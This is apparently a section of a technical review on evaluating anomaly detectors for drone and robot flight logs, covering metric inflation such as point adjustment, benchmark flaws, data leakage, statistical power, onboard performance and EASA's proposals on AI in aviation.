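*A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) applies an approach similar to AeroTSBoost's to ESA's open competition. The pipeline computes statistics for each window, measures how closely the window resembles short patterns from known anomalies, and combines models trained separately for each channel. The competition scores the detection of any sufficiently unusual event and counts a commanded reset the same as a real anomaly, so a detector with a high score could still raise alarms about events the engineers caused themselves.

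## Experiments that test the benchmarks and metrics

A detector can also score well because of the scoring rule or the test data. Since about 2020, several groups have tested the benchmarks themselves. Most used general time series, such as server loads, heart signals and water-treatment records, so only some of their findings apply to flight logs.

### Point adjustment

Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment in 2018. If a detector raises an alarm at any point in a faulty stretch, this rule counts every point in the stretch as detected. The reasoning, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that after one alarm a human operator can examine the record and find the rest of the anomaly.

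*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that under this rule even random scores can rival the best published detectors. Suppose a record has 100,000 points, 10% of which lie in 50 faulty stretches of 200 points each, and a detector raises an alarm at random on 2% of all points.

1. The chance that it misses all 200 points of a stretch is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 0.018, so it hits about 49 of the 50 stretches.
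2. Point adjustment credits it with every point in those stretches, about 9,820 of 10,000. Recall is 0.98.
3. It raises about 1,800 false alarms on the 90,000 normal points. Precision is 9,820 / (9,820 + 1,800), or 0.85.
4. F1 is 0.91.

Without adjustment, only 200 of the detector's 2,000 alarms are correct, and F1 is 0.03. The rule multiplies the number of correct alarms by almost 50 and leaves the number of false ones unchanged. The effect depends on the length of the stretches, and if they were only 10 points long, the adjusted F1 would be 0.27.

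Faults in flight logs are long enough for the adjustment to have its full effect. In ALFA, a fault lasts 24 seconds on average, or 240 points at 10 Hz, and about 18% of the flight time is faulty. The same random alarm would get an adjusted F1 of about 0.95 there, higher than the window F1 of the real detectors FG-DeformT (0.933) and TGTV (0.920).

Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real data in *Position*. On SWaT, a water-treatment test plant, random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.963, while the best of seven published detectors reached 0.941. Without adjustment, the random scores reached 0.218. Sarfraz and colleagues describe their random detector as a coin toss at every time step, but a coin toss would reach only about 0.36 with adjustment. The published figures are consistent with giving each step a random score and then choosing the most favourable threshold.

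The rule also inflates the scores of real detectors. In an illustration in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without changing the alarms.

The main results on flight logs do not depend on point adjustment. Wei and colleagues compute F1 from unadjusted windows, and Wang and colleagues compare each window's score with a threshold and count the results. Keipour and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which a flight with even one false alarm counts as a failure. Sezgin's detection rate by flight is as lenient as point adjustment, because one alarm is enough to count as a detection, but Sezgin also reports false alarms per hour, which helps readers judge that rate. Only Sentinel's average F1 of 88.6% on server, spacecraft and water-treatment data appears to be adjusted. In Sarfraz and colleagues' tests, unadjusted scores on such data were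 mostly far lower.

### The rules that replaced it

Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, a rule that credits a whole faulty stretch only if the detector flags at least K% of it. A random alarm on 2% of points flags about 4 points in a stretch of 200, so it has practically no chance of reaching 20%. *Navigating the Metric Maze* describes another repair, which requires an alarm within the first k steps of the fault. With k = 20, the random detector's F1 drops from 0.91 to 0.44. The paper recommends a composite score that combines precision by point with recall by event, which gives the random detector 0.18.

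Two other families of scores allow for small errors in timing. Affiliation scores measure how close in time the alarms are to the true fault stretches. VUS scores add a tolerance buffer around each stretch and average over many buffer widths.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether detectors with no skill can still do well under the newer rules. The 41 attempts included random numbers, random walks, single spikes and an alarm that never stops. The test data were 250 series with one anomaly each. An attempt succeeded if it reached at least 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors. The table shows how often the best of several attempts succeeded:

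| Score | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| AUPRC | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

A detector run once rarely gets a misleadingly high result on any of these metrics, but running it with many random seeds and reporting only the best run can produce one. AUROC is vulnerable to this because each series contains a single anomaly. A slowly drifting anomaly score can happen to be high throughout that anomaly, and with enough seeds this will happen in at least one run.

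An ALFA flight also has a single faulty stretch, so the warning about AUROC applies directly. AUPRC may protect less on ALFA than in Lyu's test because faulty points make up a larger share of the data. That share, which determines the AUPRC of a random score, is about 18% in ALFA and was 0.34% in a typical series in Lyu's test. In the NAB collection, where anomalies are more common, one of the metrics based on precision and recall also failed after many attempts.

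Researchers still disagree about which score to use. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) advises against point adjustment but recommends two corrected versions of the affiliation score, along with VUS. Lyu tested only the original affiliation score, so this advice does not strictly conflict with Lyu's. In their 2024 benchmark study, *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos found that the original score gave 0.95 to alarms that came entirely before the anomaly, and they chose VUS-PR.

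A tolerance buffer makes sense for UAV-SEAD because people marked its anomalies by eye. ALFA's labels are accurate to about 0.2 seconds, and an alarm before the fault is false, so a buffer would count some false alarms as correct detections.

*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds that a wider buffer raises the score of a random detector as well. It corrects for this by rescaling a score V:

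adjusted V = (V − V_random) / (V_max − V_random)

where V_random is the average score of a random detector and V_max is the score of a perfect one. The same formula helps with the two ALFA detectors. If the alarm that never stops serves as the no-skill detector, FG-DeformT's F1 of 0.933 becomes about 0.30, because that alarm already gets 0.90 on its windows. TGTV's 0.920 becomes about 0.89.

### Flaws in the test data

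In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular benchmarks, from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a set of server records. They found four flaws: anomalies that are trivial to detect, too many anomalies, wrong labels, and anomalies that mostly come at the end of the time series.

Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if one line of basic MATLAB code solves it, and 316 of Yahoo's 367 series are trivial in this sense. For more than half of the series, the line needed only one constant. These one-liners aren't working detectors, because they searched for the best constants separately for each series. But good results on series that one line can solve are no evidence that a large network was needed.

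The NASA data come from the Curiosity and SMAP missions, and Hundman and colleagues tested their LSTM detector on them. According to Wu and Keogh, about half of the anomalies change the signal by many orders of magnitude. In others, a varying signal suddenly freezes, which a check for three equal values in a row would catch. They consider perhaps 10% of the examples mildly challenging. In three of the series, a single anomaly fills more than half of the test data. In one Curiosity channel, the signal freezes three times in much the same way, but only one freeze is labeled as an anomaly, so a detector that found all three would be scored as having two false alarms.

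Wu and Keogh advise researchers to abandon all four collections. They built a replacement, the UCR archive, with 250 series that contain one anomaly each, so a detector only has to pick the most suspicious place. Liu and Paparrizos object that real records usually contain several anomalies, that many of the archive's anomalies are artificial and that it leaves other suspicious stretches unlabelled. They also think data shouldn't be discarded just for being easy, because it is informative when a sophisticated method fails on an easy problem. This is a good reason to keep easy series in a benchmark, but not to rank detectors by them.

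Some of these flaws also affect flight logs. In ALFA's faulty flights, the healthy part always comes first and the fault lasts until the recording ends. A detector that only output the number of seconds since the recording began would therefore score every faulty moment higher than every healthy one within each faulty flight, giving an AUROC of 1. Sezgin's forecaster, also scored within each flight, reached 0.908. A detector trained on fault labels could learn to infer elapsed time, for example from a battery voltage that falls throughout the flight, though this comparison doesn't show that Sezgin's forecaster does so.

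ALFA may also contain trivial faults. Wang and colleagues list engine speed among their input channels, and 23 of the flights have an engine cut. If that channel is a true measurement, a single lower limit on it could detect many of the cuts. As with the frozen signals in the NASA data, the check for equal values would immediately detect a frozen airspeed sensor, which a variational autoencoder can score as more normal than a working one.

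### Simple methods against deep ones

Sarfraz and colleagues compared the published detectors with methods that take minutes to write. One was the reconstruction error of PCA. Another was the length of the reading vector, the square root of the sum of its squared values, which requires no training. The table shows F1 without point adjustment on SWaT, on WADI (a water-distribution plant, in its 112-sensor version) and on records from 28 servers:

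| Detector | SWaT | WADI | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA error | 0.833 | 0.655 | 0.572 |
| One graph layer and one LSTM layer | 0.829 | 0.596 | 0.550 |
| Graph deviation network | 0.810 | 0.571 | 0.526 |
| TranAD | 0.799 | 0.511 | 0.457 |
| Length of the reading vector | 0.782 | 0.513 | 0.404 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.773 | 0.441 | 0.415 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.765 | 0.503 | 0.426 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.101 | 0.080 |

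They also trained a single linear layer to imitate the output of each trained network. The linear copy of the graph deviation network scored 0.808 on SWaT, against 0.810 for the original. The linear copy of TranAD scored 0.572 on WADI, against 0.511 for the original. On these data, anything the networks had learned beyond a linear relation did not help them find anomalies.

PCA's lead on SWaT is uncertain. Before thresholding, Sarfraz and colleagues rescaled each sensor's errors in one of several ways and kept the best result for each detector. Depending on the scaling, PCA's F1 on SWaT ranged from 0.756 to 0.833 and the graph deviation network's from 0.685 to 0.810. The choice of scaling therefore changed each detector's F1 by more than the 0.023 gap between their best scores. Sarfraz and colleagues also say that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark. Their result is better evidence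 that the deep detectors have no clear advantage than that PCA is the best method.

Liu and Paparrizos ran a larger comparison called TSB-AD. They collected 1,070 series from 40 data sets, removed many with doubtful labels, and tested 40 detectors after tuning each on separate series. On series with one channel, a version of PCA that works on windows came first, and more than half of the top 12 were statistical methods. On series with several channels, which are more like flight logs, a convolutional network had the highest average score, followed by OmniAnomaly, PCA and an LSTM forecaster, with an autoencoder sixth. Simple networks generally did better than elaborate transformers.

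Studies since then have mostly kept simple methods as the minimum to beat:

- *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) found that the absolute value of the raw input already works well as an anomaly score.
- *Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) includes a linear model that predicts each channel from its own last eight values.
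- *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) includes a linear regression that predicts a summary of each channel from all the others, and applies no point adjustment to any detector.
- *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) reports scores of 19.0 to 27.6 for older deep detectors, including the LSTM-VAE. For comparison, it cites scores on the UCR archive of 55.6 for DAMP, which compares each stretch of a series with earlier ones, and 72.8 for the best method in its list.

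*Disjoint or Overlapping?* also concludes that deep detectors can do better than those older figures suggest, so the low scores may partly come from how earlier researchers ran the detectors.

PCA was less successful on drones, scoring slightly below the LSTM autoencoder on UAV-SEAD and barely above chance on ALFA. Using raw values as the score also failed for two of the Verona arm's three kinds of fault. The simple method that did well on ALFA was Keipour and colleagues' linear predictor. Simple baselines are still needed on drones, because a neural network's score on flight logs means little without a linear predictor tested on the same flights.

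### Thresholds tuned on the test labels

Many papers report the "best F1", the highest F1 that any threshold gives on the test data, found using the test labels. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) defends the practice as a way to compare the quality of anomaly scores separately from that of threshold rules. That is a fair aim, but AUPRC serves it too, without giving a number that looks like performance in service.

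Best F1 can hide false alarms that an operator would see. For example, a team might set its threshold so that 1% of the windows from calm flights exceed it. If the test flights take place in stronger wind, where healthy scores are twice as high, the detector might raise false alarms on 15% of the healthy windows. Computing best F1 would mean raising the threshold until most of those alarms disappeared, using labels that the operator doesn't have. In real tests of the robot arm that plugged in cables, the threshold from normal runs gave only about half the F1 of the best threshold when a person pushed the arm.

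Best F1 also has a lower bound, because the threshold can always be set low enough to flag every point. If 18% of the points are faulty, as in ALFA, no detector can have a best F1 below 0.31.

Tuning on test labels can also create differences between detectors. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examines detectors that look for unusual graphs (networks of linked nodes). Training produces several saved versions of each detector, and researchers must choose one. When they chose the version with the best test score, a statistical test of whether 12 detectors differ gave a p-value of 0.0003. Under two rules that used no test labels, the p-values were 0.027 and 0.068, which is weaker evidence of a difference. The study used graphs rather than flight logs, but researchers who train detectors on flights also have to choose a version.

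Wang and colleagues set TGTV's threshold on validation flights and keep it fixed for the test flights. This makes their F1 closer to what an operator could expect than the best F1 scores that Wei and colleagues report.

### Leakage between windows

In Wei and colleagues' data, each window has 96 time steps and starts 8 steps after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 88 steps. If researchers randomly assign 80% of these windows to training, 96% of the test windows will have at least one direct neighbour in the training set. A program could then label each test window by copying the label of the nearest training window. In a flight with one fault, the label changes only once, so the program would mislabel only one or two windows. But it would have no way of detecting faults, so it would fail on a new flight.

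The clearest case on flight logs is He and colleagues' comparison on ALFA, where the LSTM's F1 fell from about 0.98 to 0.616 when they held out whole flights for testing.

AeroTSBoost, the boosted-tree model that Wei and colleagues tested on UAV-SEAD, also scored worse under stricter splits. Its AUPRC fell from 0.752 on the chronological split to 0.607 on the purged split and 0.639 on held-out flights. Most of the decline had a cause other than the removal of near-copies, although that removal might seem to explain the drop to 0.607.

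Three facts are evidence against that. In an average flight, about 18 seconds of validation data separate the training and test data. This gap is longer than a window, so training and test windows overlap only in short flights. The LSTM autoencoder, which never uses fault labels, lost a larger share of its score (from 0.242 to 0.145). And AeroTSBoost's AUROC hardly changed (from 0.952 to 0.944).

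A better explanation is that the test set changed. The purge removed an estimated 13 of the roughly 24 test windows in an average flight, and 65% of the anomalous test windows. If that estimate is right, the share of anomalous windows fell from 10.6% to about 8%, and AUPRC falls when anomalies become rarer. The score on held-out flights is a better guide to performance on new flights, because testing on separate flights rules out both shared samples and recognition of how a particular aircraft behaved that day.

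A detector can still learn shortcuts when the data are split by time or by flight. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) ranks four ways of splitting data, from shuffled windows to a test on the last 25% of each class. It warns that even with the strictest split, a detector can learn to recognise the session if each kind of attack was recorded in a separate one. RoAD's recordings with extra weight and the mapping drone with the shifted centre of gravity have the same weakness. ALFA largely avoids it, because its faulty flights contain both healthy and faulty flying.

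### How much 47 flights can show

Keipour and colleagues' linear detector classified 19 of 22 flights correctly, or 86%. A different set of 22 flights could easily have given a different figure. Wilson's method computes a 95% interval for a proportion p from n cases, with z = 1.96:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The detector classified 19 of 22 flights correctly, which gives a confidence interval of 67% to 95%, so it could misclassify anywhere from one flight in three to one in twenty. It detected 15 of the 17 faults, with an interval of 66% to 97%. Sezgin's strict setting detected 82.8% of the failed flights, about 30 of 36, with an interval of 68% to 92%. The intervals for the two detectors overlap too much to determine from these data which one finds more faults.

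Testing both detectors on the same flights helps, because flights that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Only the flights on which they disagree count. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would go either way with equal probability, like a coin toss. The table shows how one-sided the disagreements on 47 flights must be before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level:

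| Flights only detector B got right | Flights only detector A must get right | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 13 points |
| 1 | 8 | 15 points |
| 2 | 10 | 17 points |
| 3 | 12 | 19 points |

At best, a test on ALFA can detect only a gap of about 13 percentage points or more between two detectors. Most studies also reserve some of the 47 flights for training, which makes the smallest detectable gap larger. With nine test flights, detector A would have to be right on six flights where B was wrong to show a difference, a gap of 67 points. TGTV's lead over LightGBM on ALFA, an AUPRC of 0.976 against 0.972, is far too small to be meaningful on so few flights. If each detector were tested on a separate set of flights, a study would need about 200 flights per detector to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 90% accuracy from 80%. UAV-SEAD and RflyMAD are large enough for that, at least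 for their common anomaly types.

Cutting the flights into windows does not solve the problem. Wei and colleagues got 5,298 windows from 46 ALFA flights, about 115 per flight. If those windows were independent, an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of ±0.8 points. But windows from one flight share the weather, the fault and the aircraft's trim, so a detector tends to get many of them right or wrong together. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent windows as

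n / ( 1 + (m − 1) · ρ )

where m is the number of windows per flight and ρ is the correlation between results within a flight. If ρ is 0.5, the 5,298 windows are worth about 91 independent ones, and the margin grows to ±6 points. Cutting the same flights into ten times as many windows would leave that number almost unchanged, because it can never exceed 46/ρ, or 92.

Wei and colleagues tested PCA, which involves almost no randomness, on UAV-SEAD. Over five runs on the same split, its AUPRC had a standard deviation of 0.0006. When whole flights were held out, the standard deviation was 0.042, about 70 times as large, presumably because each run tested on different flights. Running five random seeds on one fixed split therefore measures only the variation from training, which is a small part of the uncertainty.

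### A protocol for flight logs

These findings support a fairly short list of rules for testing a detector on flight logs:

1. Hold out whole flights, and do it before cutting windows or computing any scaling. Where possible, also hold out whole days or aircraft, and mix healthy and faulty flights within each session.
2. Set the threshold on validation flights and freeze it. A detector meant to need no fault labels should get its threshold from healthy flights alone.
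3. Score by event. Report the share of faults detected and the number of false alarms per flight hour, and count any alarm before the fault as false.
4. Report the median and the longest detection delay, and list missed faults separately so that they do not disappear from the average.
5. Run simple baselines on the same flights: an alarm that never stops, the time since take-off, a fixed limit on each channel, PCA and a linear predictor of the aircraft's response to commands. If the detector uses fault labels, add boosted trees. Give every baseline as much tuning as the new detector.
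6. Train with several random seeds and report all the runs, or at least their mean and spread, never only the best.
7. Compute intervals by resampling whole flights instead of windows, and compare two detectors on the same flights.

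## Detectors running on board, and what regulators ask of them

A detector tested on recorded flights in full accordance with that protocol can still be of little use in the air. In flight, it has only the samples that have already arrived, it runs on a small computer, and it must raise the alarm while the aircraft can still be saved.

### Where the delay comes from

Some processing steps that work on a recorded log, such as filling a gap by interpolating from both sides, need samples that a live detector does not have yet. A network that reads a window in both directions can run live once the whole window has arrived, but its score for the first moment of a five-second window comes five seconds late.

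Detection delay includes the time it takes for enough of the fault to enter the window, for the next decision to fall due, and for the computer to do the calculation. Some designs then wait for a second or third alarm. The calculation is often the smallest part. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) describes a detector that uses the drone's sound instead of its log. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer made for robots, it processed each two-second window in about 20 milliseconds. That figure is an average over 1,000 calls to the network, so it measures the computer's speed and not the time from a fault to an alarm. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) presents an autoencoder for use during flight that takes in only 25 heading values, but these span five seconds.

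### False alarms per flight hour

Suppose a detector makes two decisions a second and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of healthy windows. It makes 7,200 decisions an hour, so it raises about 72 false alarms per flight hour.

The usual remedy is to require several alarms in a row. How well this works depends on whether the errors are independent. Neighbouring windows overlap, and a gust lasts longer than half a second, so one false alarm makes the next more likely. The table compares independent errors with persistent ones, where each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another. An unbroken run of false alarms counts as one. The last column gives the average delay between the start of a fault and the alarm, for a detector that recognises each faulty window with 50% probability, about the share that the LSTM-VAE detected on ALFA.

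| Alarms required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, persistent errors | Average wait after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 36 | 1 s |
| 2 | 0.7 | 18 | 3 s |
| 3 | 0.007 | 9 | 7 s |
| 5 | almost none | 2.3 | 31 s |
| 7 | almost none | 0.6 | 127 s |

Requiring two alarms in a row is nearly enough to keep false alarms below one an hour if the detector's errors are independent, but it takes seven if the errors persist. A weak detector would then be too slow to be useful, because the recordings of engine cuts in ALFA last 16 seconds on average. A detector that recognised every faulty window would need only 3.5 seconds to raise seven alarms. On real flights, the strict setting of Sezgin's forecaster also cut false alarms but slowed detection.

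A cumulative sum (CUSUM) uses more of the information in the scores than a count of alarms does. It keeps a running total that rises by the amount each score exceeds a set level, falls by any shortfall, and never drops below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, so several moderately high scores can trigger an alarm that no single one would. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026), which applies methods from particle physics to drones with damaged blades, reports an average CUSUM delay of 15.8 windows. The blades were damaged for the whole flight, so the delay may be different for a fault that begins in mid-air. An LSTM autoencoder in the same study did worse than the CUSUM, with an AUROC of 0.551. The paper attributes this to a lack of training data, as the data set has only 18 flights.

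### Speed, memory and power

*VARADE* (Mascolini, Gaiardelli and colleagues, 2024) measured both the accuracy and the computing load of detectors. The study used the Verona robot arm from the RoAD recordings and again trained on normal runs of its 30 actions. In the 82-minute test, a person caused 125 collisions by hand. The detectors ran on a Jetson Xavier NX and a faster Jetson AGX Orin, two small computers connected to the arm's sensors.

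VARADE forecasts the next reading from the last 512 readings of 86 channels. Each of its eight layers merges neighbouring time steps in pairs, which halves the length of the record and keeps memory traffic low. It outputs a mean and a variance for the next reading, but uses only the variance as the anomaly score, on the theory that forecasts become less certain when the robot behaves abnormally. It therefore never compares its forecast with the actual reading, and a collision can raise the score only once the readings it affects are in the input. A fault that makes the signals smoother might lower the score.

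The added power and memory below are the differences from the idle AGX Orin.

| Detector | AUROC | Decisions per second, Xavier NX | Decisions per second, AGX Orin | Added power (W) | Added memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARADE | 0.844 | 14.9 | 26.5 | 2.7 | 1,251 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.810 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 966 |
| LSTM forecaster | 0.719 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 825 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.718 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 9.4 | 284 |
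| Boosted-tree forecaster | 0.655 | 20.6 | 44.1 | 2.2 | 363 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.629 | 4.6 | 10.7 | 1.6 | 73 |

The power readings from the Xavier NX are less useful because its graphics processor was already 52% busy when the board was supposed to be idle. The board even appeared to draw less power with Isolation Forest running than with no detector.

VARADE was the most accurate detector and the second fastest, but on the Xavier NX it could score only about one in 13 of the motion sensors' 200 readings a second. Every detector has the same AUROC on both boards, to three decimals, so the accuracy figures probably come from scoring the full recording and don't include any loss from readings that a slow board had to skip. More decisions also mean more chances for a false alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, VARADE's 15 decisions a second would produce about 540 an hour.

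The ranking may not hold elsewhere. A year earlier, the same group reported an AUROC of 0.51 for an autoencoder on collisions with this arm, compared with 0.81 in this study. A drone also has to lift its computer, which imposes a weight limit that a fixed arm doesn't have.

In *Fly Aware*, Silverstein, Kathiari and colleagues (2025) built an LSTM autoencoder for drones that reads 17 channels of attitude, velocity and position. They trained it on simulated flights and logs of MAVLink messages, the format many drones use to communicate with the ground. A plug-in for a ground-control program records the relevant messages, and a web service returns the network's results in real time. This suggests that the detector runs on the ground, where weight and power hardly matter but losing the radio link would stop it from working. The abstract describes the system as lightweight and its performance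 as competitive on simulated and real data, but gives no figures for speed, memory, power or accuracy.

Keipour and colleagues' linear detector took about two seconds on average to notice a fault. They wrote it for a robot software framework, and their aeroplane carried a Jetson TX2 computer. Mowla and colleagues' figure of 6 milliseconds per step came from simulated data. None of these figures comes from a neural network reading a drone's flight data on board and raising alarms in the air.

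### Warning of lost control

A fault alarm doesn't indicate how close an aircraft is to losing control, and an aircraft with a fault may still have plenty of margin. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (*PNAS*, July 2026), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, based in Delft and Wageningen, tried to monitor that margin. The paper covers the same 247 flights as their 2025 preprint.

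The researchers cut 10% or 15% off the blades of one rotor at a time and had the drone hover, circle and fly between the corners of a box, sometimes in the wind of a large fan. When they cut off 30%, the drone repeatedly shot upwards out of control, and at 15% it did so occasionally on demanding courses. Their indicator is again the correlation between successive rotor speeds, computed over 0.6 seconds.

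A second, similar drone shows how this aim differs from fault detection. A person flew it using control software that relies less on the accelerometers, and it could still hover with 55% of a blade gone. An ideal propeller-fault alarm would go off at 15% damage on both drones, although only the first was in danger at that point. The correlation rose with damage on both, but it reflects the stability of the aircraft and controller together.

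Van Beers and colleagues state that the indicator doesn't yet show how far away the critical point is or what is causing the instability, and that wind can raise it about as much as 10% damage does. At 15% damage, a reading from a drone with a damaged rear rotor exceeded one from a healthy drone 83% of the time, compared with 70% for a damaged front rotor. The difference is probably because the battery sits at the back and makes the rear rotors work harder. Their statistics treat the four rotors in one flight as independent, so the true intervals are probably wider than the printed ones. They computed everything after the flights.

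*Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* uses the same signal to forecast the time left before loss of control. Several copies of one detector look back over different lengths of time, for example 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. As control deteriorates, signs of danger appear first in the most recent data, so the copy with the shortest window reacts first. If the trend continues, the copy with the longest window should react 0.9 seconds later, and this delay is the forecast. If the middle copy reacts sooner than expected, the program shortens the forecast.

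The test covered 91 real losses of control on four small drones. In 83 of them, a very fast spin made the drone oscillate until it tipped past 90°. On one drone with 49 such flights, this method warned before the spin had even begun in one flight, while four recurrent networks did so in 6 to 32 flights. Its forecast there averaged about 0.44 seconds, which is enough for an automatic controller but not for a person. The countdown transferred poorly to the two drones that had flyaways, with an average error of about 3 seconds on one and 0.7 seconds on the other.

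The researchers estimate that this calculation needs less computing than a recurrent network with three or more units. That matters for the lightest drone tested, which weighed 56 grams with its batteries. But they ran the method in Python on recorded flights, and they exclude sudden failures such as collisions, which give no gradual warning.

### What regulators propose

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sets out plans to ask for evidence in proportion to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. An AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. By that reasoning, a detector that helps a mechanic search yesterday's logs would need much less evidence than one whose alarm ends a flight.

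EASA also classifies systems by the human's role. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention in real time. A detector that warns a remote pilot would presumably be Level 1. One that opened a parachute by itself would be Level 2 or 3, depending on whether a person was supervising it.

The rules are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA published draft detailed specifications for trustworthy AI for comment. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover Levels 1 and 2 and include unsupervised learning, so normal-only detectors fall within their scope. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal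 will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. For Level 3, EASA has so far issued a concept paper, which it released for comment in June 2026.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and EASA agreed in June 2026 to hold regular leadership reviews of certification and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). The agreement sets no requirement for learned fault detectors.

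Run-time assurance is a different approach, in which a simple, trusted monitor supervises a complex function and switches to a safe backup when the function leaves its limits. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes it for aircraft. Engineers must be able to verify the monitor, which is difficult if the monitor is a neural network. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, write that certification guidance calls for monitoring environmental conditions during operation and checking that they match the training data. A learned fault detector would therefore need its own monitor, for example one that detects when the wind or payload is outside the range covered by the training flights.

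### The evidence beside the proposals

EASA suggests that authorities ask, among other things, whether validation covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, whether the data are representative, and how the operator will notice declining performance after the system enters service. The published studies only partly answer the first two questions. ALFA, for example, covers only sudden faults on one aeroplane.

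To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises less than one false alarm per 100 hours, a team needs about 300 hours of healthy flight without a false alarm. UAV-SEAD has 38 hours of flights with no known anomaly. A detector that raised no false alarms in those 38 hours would only rule out rates above about one per 13 hours.

EASA also asks whether the human's role is realistic. *MAVFI* tested what happens after an alarm, but in a simulator with an automatic recovery routine. The drone studies described here did not measure whether a pilot could act on an alarm in time.

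None of them reports long routine use of a learned detector on drones or robots either. EASA slides published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, give an overview of concrete AI uses in aviation. The overview includes obstacle detection for delivery drones and troubleshooting support for mechanics, but no onboard fault detector. The closest thing to routine service is the pilot project on the SMAP satellite, where engineers on the ground judged every alarm.
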